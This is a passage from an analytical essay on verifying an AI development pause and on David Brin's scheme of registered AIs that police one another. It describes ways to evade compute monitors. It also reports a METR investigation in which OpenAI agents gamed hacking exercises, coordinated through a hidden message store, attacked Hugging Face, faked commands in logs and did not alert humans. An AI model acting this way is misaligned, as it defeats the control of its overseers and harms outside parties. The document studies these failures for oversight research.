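So satellites alone could not have enforced the letter's GPT-4 threshold against a determined cheat, though they could help enforce a limit on much larger runs. Sales records narrow the gap by linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for several very large hidden sites. They also admit that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

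Better algorithms weaken every method that counts chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests, on 2,048 chips in under two months. That is about a sixth of the computation usually estimated for GPT-4. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer could also cheat by splitting one large run across several small, innocent-looking data centres.

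### Watching the declared chips

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in known data centres are doing, because a company may claim to be answering customers' questions while it trains a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The chip, network and sensor methods can probably be evaded until engineers do much more work on them.

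Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor of this kind. He clamped a probe to one chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work (answering queries or sitting idle). A program learned that pattern and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. This matters because earlier detectors did much worse against unfamiliar disguises. One had 98% accuracy but detected only 43% of training under one disguise. Across five kinds of disguise, Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

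The monitor has a serious weakness. Inspectors must first record permitted work on the owner's chips, and if the owner trains a model during that recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. In one test, the recording used to set the alarm level lasted less than half an hour and included about 90 seconds of training. Because of this, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors would have had no warning. Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and did not test an owner who adapts to the monitor.

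Network taps are another possible way to check a pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway device that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare it with what the owner declared. The design is still schematic. Cloud companies already collect cruder information, such as power draw and network use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers using it can recognise training with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training across several providers.

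### How much lead a pause costs

If the leader is 3 months ahead and pauses for 6 months, a rival outside the agreement that keeps its usual pace ends up 3 months ahead. But the rival may slow down. At half its usual pace, it would only draw level, and at a quarter, the leader would still be 1.5 months ahead.

Three months is a realistic starting point. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model had first matched the score of each leading open-weight model, the kind anyone can download. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The comparison covers only public models, so it would miss a secret laboratory, and companies may have reached those scores earlier in private.

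Other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in hacking ability. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader with a seven-month lead would still be a month ahead after a six-month pause, even if the rival never slowed down.

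The value of r is much less certain. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. The gap shows no clear trend, so the followers seem to have roughly kept pace with the leaders, which would put r close to 1. But the leaders were advancing throughout, and rivals learn from a leader's published methods, from people who change jobs, and from seeing which approaches work. They can also train on the answers a leader's models give (distillation). One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thinks American companies have made distillation harder and that Chinese developers are falling behind as a result.

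When the leader stops, the rival has nothing new to copy, so r should fall. But it probably falls late, because the rival can keep learning from what the leader has already released until it catches up. If r stays at 1 for three months and then drops to 0.25, the rival finishes three-quarters of a month ahead. A rival that depends on copying would therefore struggle to pull away, but the leader would still lose its three-month lead. And r could rise if researchers moved to the rival, as Brin expects, or if the rival stole the leader's model.

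### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

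The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in the group's model is two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Because research continues while the big run waits, a 42-day delay sets progress back only a few days, which gives rivals very little advantage and the world hardly any extra time.

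What a pause halts seems to matter more than how long it lasts. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if developers applied it throughout.

Anthropic's decision shows that a leading company will hold back a training run before its rivals agree to do the same. It shows little about how a rival would behave during a real halt, since Anthropic chose the timing and kept working. One commenter asked whether the company had finished pretraining its latest models and reached a natural gap. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

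Lifland wants a far more drastic pause, one that would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland thus takes Brin's fear of a holdout seriously, but would use the American lead to make time for negotiation.

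### What would settle the dispute

Governments could test some of this directly. One team could hide a training run in a working data centre with thousands of chips while another team, not told whether there was a run, tried to find it. In a second exercise, a team could hide a cluster of 3,000 chips somewhere in a cooperating country. If inspectors failed at both, even with help from whistleblowers and sales records, Brin's point about hidden laboratories would be a strong reason not to rely on a pause. If they usually succeeded, his argument would apply only to countries that refuse inspection.

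One way to estimate r is to see whether followers fall further behind when leaders hold back their newest models or block distillation. If they do, rivals depend on the leaders, and a pause would do less harm than Brin thinks. A census of the unaccounted-for chips would show whether trading firms or anyone else had quietly built a large cluster, and hiring records from any halted line of research would show where its people went. The most important figure is the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Each time it falls tenfold, a site a tenth of the size can do the same work, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find the smallest sites.

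## Brin's alternative: separate AIs that police one another

Brin would let AI development continue and rely on the AIs to catch one another's wrongdoing. He made the case in a July 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, and has since repeated it on his blog and in *Ailien Minds*. He calls the principle reciprocal accountability, under which rivals of similar strength watch one another and expose what they find.

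### Three assumed forms

Brin (2023) says in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* that nearly everyone in the field pictures future AIs in one of three forms. In the first, each AI remains the servant of the company or state that built it. In the second, AIs copy themselves without limit and spread into every computer they can reach, like the creature in the 1958 film *The Blob*. In the third, they merge into a single ruler like Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films. Talking to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the Mindplex podcast, Brin compared these forms to feudalism, chaos and absolute monarchy, respectively.

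Brin thinks all three forms would end badly. Feudalism lasted for thousands of years but oppressed almost everyone outside the castle, and he doubts that AIs much cleverer than their owners would stay under their control. If they escaped, the second form would follow, and endless copying would leave no particular AI to hold responsible. A single ruler would have no equal to point out its mistakes, so it would keep believing them, as flattered kings did. Brin also quotes Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who asked how anyone could imagine giving an AI in any of these forms citizenship or a vote.

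Brin is wrong when he says, as he often does, that nobody in AI has considered setting the systems against one another. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AIs to debate in front of a human judge, because a rival could point out flaws that the judge would miss. Brin's proposal adds a lasting rivalry between AIs that have something of their own to lose.

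### Why he expects built-in laws to fail

Brin expects superintelligent AIs to find ways around built-in rules for good behaviour, the obvious alternative to having AIs police one another. On the Jacobs podcast If/When (2023), he said that superintelligent beings under laws "use that super-intelligence to become lawyers". He generalises from Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which had to obey three laws, the first of which forbade harming humans. The cleverest of them eventually reasoned that protecting humanity could justify harming a person.

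Brin also argues that companies have little incentive to pay for embedding such laws deeply and checking that every system follows them. Priests and gurus have preached ethics for at least six thousand years, and he thinks they mostly improved people who already meant to behave. On the web page for his book, he adds that the text AIs learn from contains innumerable counterexamples to the ethical values they are taught.

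The lawyer argument assumes that the AI wants something the law forbids. Developers now mostly try to train models to prefer acceptable behaviour, and an AI that truly had those preferences would have no reason to look for loopholes. Brin's objection therefore applies fully only where that training falls short.

### An identity that somebody can trace

Brin's first step is individuation, which would make each powerful AI a distinct, lasting individual with a traceable identity. Without that, there is nobody to reward or penalize. When a reader recommended a system in which AI agents bid for tasks and earn reputations, Brin (2026), in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, replied that it would still need incentives for accountability, which work only on entities with individuality.

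The second step is registration, an idea he credits to Guy Huntington, who has proposed a legal identity framework for AI systems and bots. Brin prefers a version with a "soul kernel", a block of memory in an identified physical computer. It would work like this:

1. The AI regularly saves summaries of its experiences, activities and motives in the kernel, and consults them wherever the bulk of its processing happens to be.
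2. At intervals somebody calls it home, and for a time it runs only in a defined space.
3. There it faces comparison with its copies and has to consolidate, choosing which versions of itself to keep and which to reabsorb.

Because the AI writes the summaries, it could leave out anything it was planning. Inspectors would therefore also need records that the AI cannot edit.

According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), the host's summary of an interview, Brin wants to require a unique digital licence for every agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks by itself. The title refers to the industry's failure to separate data from commands. A language model receives both as text, so a sentence in a web page can act as a command. It is hard to hold an agent responsible for its conduct if any message it reads can redirect it.

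Engineers working on agent identity usually trace an agent back to a human. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed that an agent carry credentials showing who sent it and what that person allowed it to do. Such tracing fits the liability that the pause letter asked for, because a court can fine a person or a company. Brin wants the AI itself to bear the consequences, which makes sense only if the AI cares about them.

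### Rivals and rewards

Brin wants "distinctly different AIs" that report one another's flaws and crimes. Humans cannot keep up with an AI that handles enormous amounts of data, but another AI of similar strength can. He thinks people will need AIs of their own, just as people attacked by a clever lawyer hire a clever lawyer to defend them.

In return, the AIs would get memory, processor time or access to resources in the physical world. An AI that grew larger while behaving well could also reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, sized to keep competing fairly.

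The splitting is essential because the other rewards undermine the equality that the plan depends on. If each successful report earned an AI 10% more computing power, ten successes would give it about 2.6 times its original computing power and presumably make it better at winning the next reward. But offspring may side with their parent, so splitting one large AI could produce a group of allies. One reason to worry about this is that, as Brin noted in May 2026, language models had passed traits to models they were training through hidden signals in the data, even when instructed not to.

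### The five arenas

Brin models this proposal on what he calls the five arenas: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. In each, rivals gain by catching one another's errors, whether they are firms, political parties, laboratories, lawyers or teams. Brin (2026) called such rivalry "the only method that ever tamed human predators".

It has rarely done so alone, since courts can send people to prison and markets depend on courts to enforce contracts. It can also fail when the rewards are wrong. Journals and universities have long valued new findings over checks of old ones, so many false scientific results survived for years.

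Brin accepts much of this. A commenter on his blog warned that rivalry could become an AI arms race and wrote, "Competitive games need rules and referees". In his July 2023 post, Brin quoted the comment, agreed "at all levels" and said that politics exists to supply such rules. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) goes further and says that some entity has to write the regulations, or every competitive system soon falls apart.

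That brings him close to the pause letter, which called for regulators, audits, tracking of powerful systems and legal liability. It also seems to conflict with his complaint that regulators are too slow for AI. The two views are compatible if officials set the rewards and penalties, which can change slowly, while the AIs watch one another and react quickly. Financial markets already work a little like this. Regulators decide what companies must disclose, and investors who bet against a company's shares look for what it has hidden.

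The last chapter of *Ailien Minds* is about disputation, or formal argument between opponents. Brin had already written about the idea in a 2000 law journal article, where he argued that the internet let people gather with their own side but had nothing like a trial or an election to bring opponents together.

Some evidence suggests that this works with AIs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments. The debaters were copies of one model, so opposing roles were enough, without the lasting selves that Brin considers essential. But the debaters were given a question to argue about. Brin also needs AIs that look for problems nobody has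 noticed, and a lasting stake may matter more for that.

### Following one report through

Suppose a registered AI, A, rents computers under false names to run unregistered copies of itself. A rival AI, B, notices the payments and reports them. Since B gains if A loses, somebody has to check B's report.

Under Brin's scheme, investigators would first call A home and compare it with its known copies. But that reveals only what A has recorded, so they would also need the rental company's accounts. A third AI, from a different developer, could search those accounts quickly, and a human court or regulator would then rule. Brin's 2023 posts describe the recall and the rewards but not this last stage, even though the scheme depends mostly on it.

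They also don't settle who funds B's reward. Giving B the memory that A forfeits would cost the public nothing, but it would give other AIs a reason to frame any large AI. American securities law suggests a better arrangement. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, so the wrongdoer's money funds the reward and an agency decides who gets it. For AIs, A's owner would pay the fine.

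False reports need a penalty as well. Let R be the reward for a report that the checkers uphold and P the penalty for one they reject. If the checkers uphold true reports with probability t and false ones with probability f, a true report gains on average when tR > (1 − t)P, and a false one loses on average when fR < (1 − f)P. With good checkers (t = 0.8, f = 0.1), any reward between a quarter of the penalty and nine times the penalty meets both conditions. With poor ones (t = 0.6, f = 0.5), the reward must be between two-thirds of the penalty and the full penalty. If the checkers cannot tell true reports from false ones, no reward meets both conditions.

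A could also pay B to keep quiet. Suppose the plot is worth 50 to A and the reward for exposing it is 10. A can afford to buy off four witnesses but not six, so a conspiracy gets more expensive with every independent rival who might notice it. Governments have used rewards for exposure against price-fixing cartels. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first member to come forward before an investigation began, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. This is good evidence for Brin's idea, but cartel members are separate firms with separate profits. Copies of one model with the same goal may keep quiet without being paid.

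### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes what about 1,200 of them did. Many had exercises they could not complete as instructed. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages in a shared software store, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

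No agent in the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. Some concluded that reporting was not their task, and some saw no way to report and did not look for one. Others raised their concerns on the message board, whose users were carrying out the attack. Many had recognised that the attack was out of bounds, including one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

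The agents still had some scruples after training. One refused to join the attack. Another restrained a fellow agent, though only over a single tactic. It vetoed that agent's plan to email a researcher from a compromised account, because this would have meant manipulating a real person, and the other agent obeyed.

This did not test Brin's scheme, because nobody had offered a reward for reporting and about 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased model. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Models do sometimes report wrongdoing. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would often contact the press or the police about serious misconduct by its users when testers gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative. However, it was reporting humans rather than other AIs, and Anthropic warned that it could act on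 misleading information.

Even so, parts of METR's account weaken Brin's case. The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and they did not report anyone either. Agents also gave themselves lasting names. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 posted keys. The agents used this crude form of individuation to coordinate better.

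Brin's rewards also assume that an AI looks after itself. Several of these agents risked ruining their own exercise to get information for the others, and one received permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Extra memory may not tempt an AI that will give up its own run for the group. (Some of them believed that they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have had little to lose.)

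The incident is also relevant to the soul kernel. Agents had faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, so the record showed one action while the computer performed another. The fakes METR found were small tests, but they show why an AI's own account of its conduct is poor evidence.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts because there was far too much text for humans to read, but the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

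Using another company's model would help, though perhaps less than Brin hopes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges favour models that resemble them, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues used a partial remedy. They mixed known violations into the material that an AI monitor had to review, which can expose a monitor that lets violations through to protect another AI.

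### Copies and mergers

Duncan Cairncross, a reader of Brin's May 2026 post, raised a more basic difficulty. A human mind runs on its own hardware, but an AI may run on shared machines, which makes it unclear what counts as the individual. Brin did not answer in the post, though the soul kernel partly addresses the difficulty because it ties the AI's identity to its home store, wherever the processing happens.

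That handles copies that return when called, but a copy that stays away is an unregistered AI. And if a thousand registered AIs run on the same model, each with its own kernel, they will have different memories but much the same inclinations. Only a few companies build the strongest models, so there are few truly different rivals, however many licences a government issues.

Goertzel objected that ten thousand AIs of similar power could fuse into one, which ten thousand humans cannot do, so Brin's plan would work only if most of them wanted to stay separate. Brin replied that this went "straight to the heart of it". He argued that single-species ecosystems are unhealthy, that unchallenged rulers keep their delusions, and that only societies that refused such rulers have built AI. Goertzel was not convinced that engineered minds must share these human failings, and thought they might find other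 ways to correct themselves. But he agreed that mutual accountability would be very important just after AI reaches human level, while AIs are still allied with competing groups of people.

In January 2026 Brin conceded that AIs could easily divide into separate units, but might find it hard to keep those units sincerely competing. He hopes the AIs will see how much more productive open societies have been, and says that at some point "you must trust your children". This appeal to the AIs' good judgement resembles the preaching that he says never restrained a predator, and he relies on it where the rewards stop working.

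### Developers who refuse to register

Brin says that secret laboratories and trading firms would ignore a moratorium. They could refuse to register their AIs just as easily, so he proposes making registration attractive by offering AIs resources, offspring and perhaps, for a limited number of them, citizenship.

His plan has an advantage over a moratorium, which lets any developer that ignores it advance while its rivals are stopped. Under his plan the rivals keep working, so a developer that refuses to register gains only the time and money the others spend on registering, and each holdout does less damage.

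Registration can also be enforced to some extent wherever an AI must deal with other people. Since 2018 European Union rules have required trading firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order. A firm can hide its research more easily than it can hide its trades from the exchange. Banks and cloud companies could likewise turn away unlicensed agents.

But a state that wants an AI for espionage has no use for a licence, and its AI could steal one. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using other people's credentials. Rewards also wouldn't help against the danger Yudkowsky fears most, a system that escapes control before anyone thinks to register it.

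Brin also does not rely on incentives alone. In 2023 he wanted AIs to be "required" to keep a soul kernel, and a mandatory licence is a ban on unlicensed agents. Finding agents that break the ban would require much the same tracking of chips and inspection of data centres as a verified pause. Brin's registered AIs could help with the search if they were rewarded for each unregistered system they found. A government could try this on a small scale by hiding unlicensed agents in a test network and offering a bounty to AIs from competing companies.
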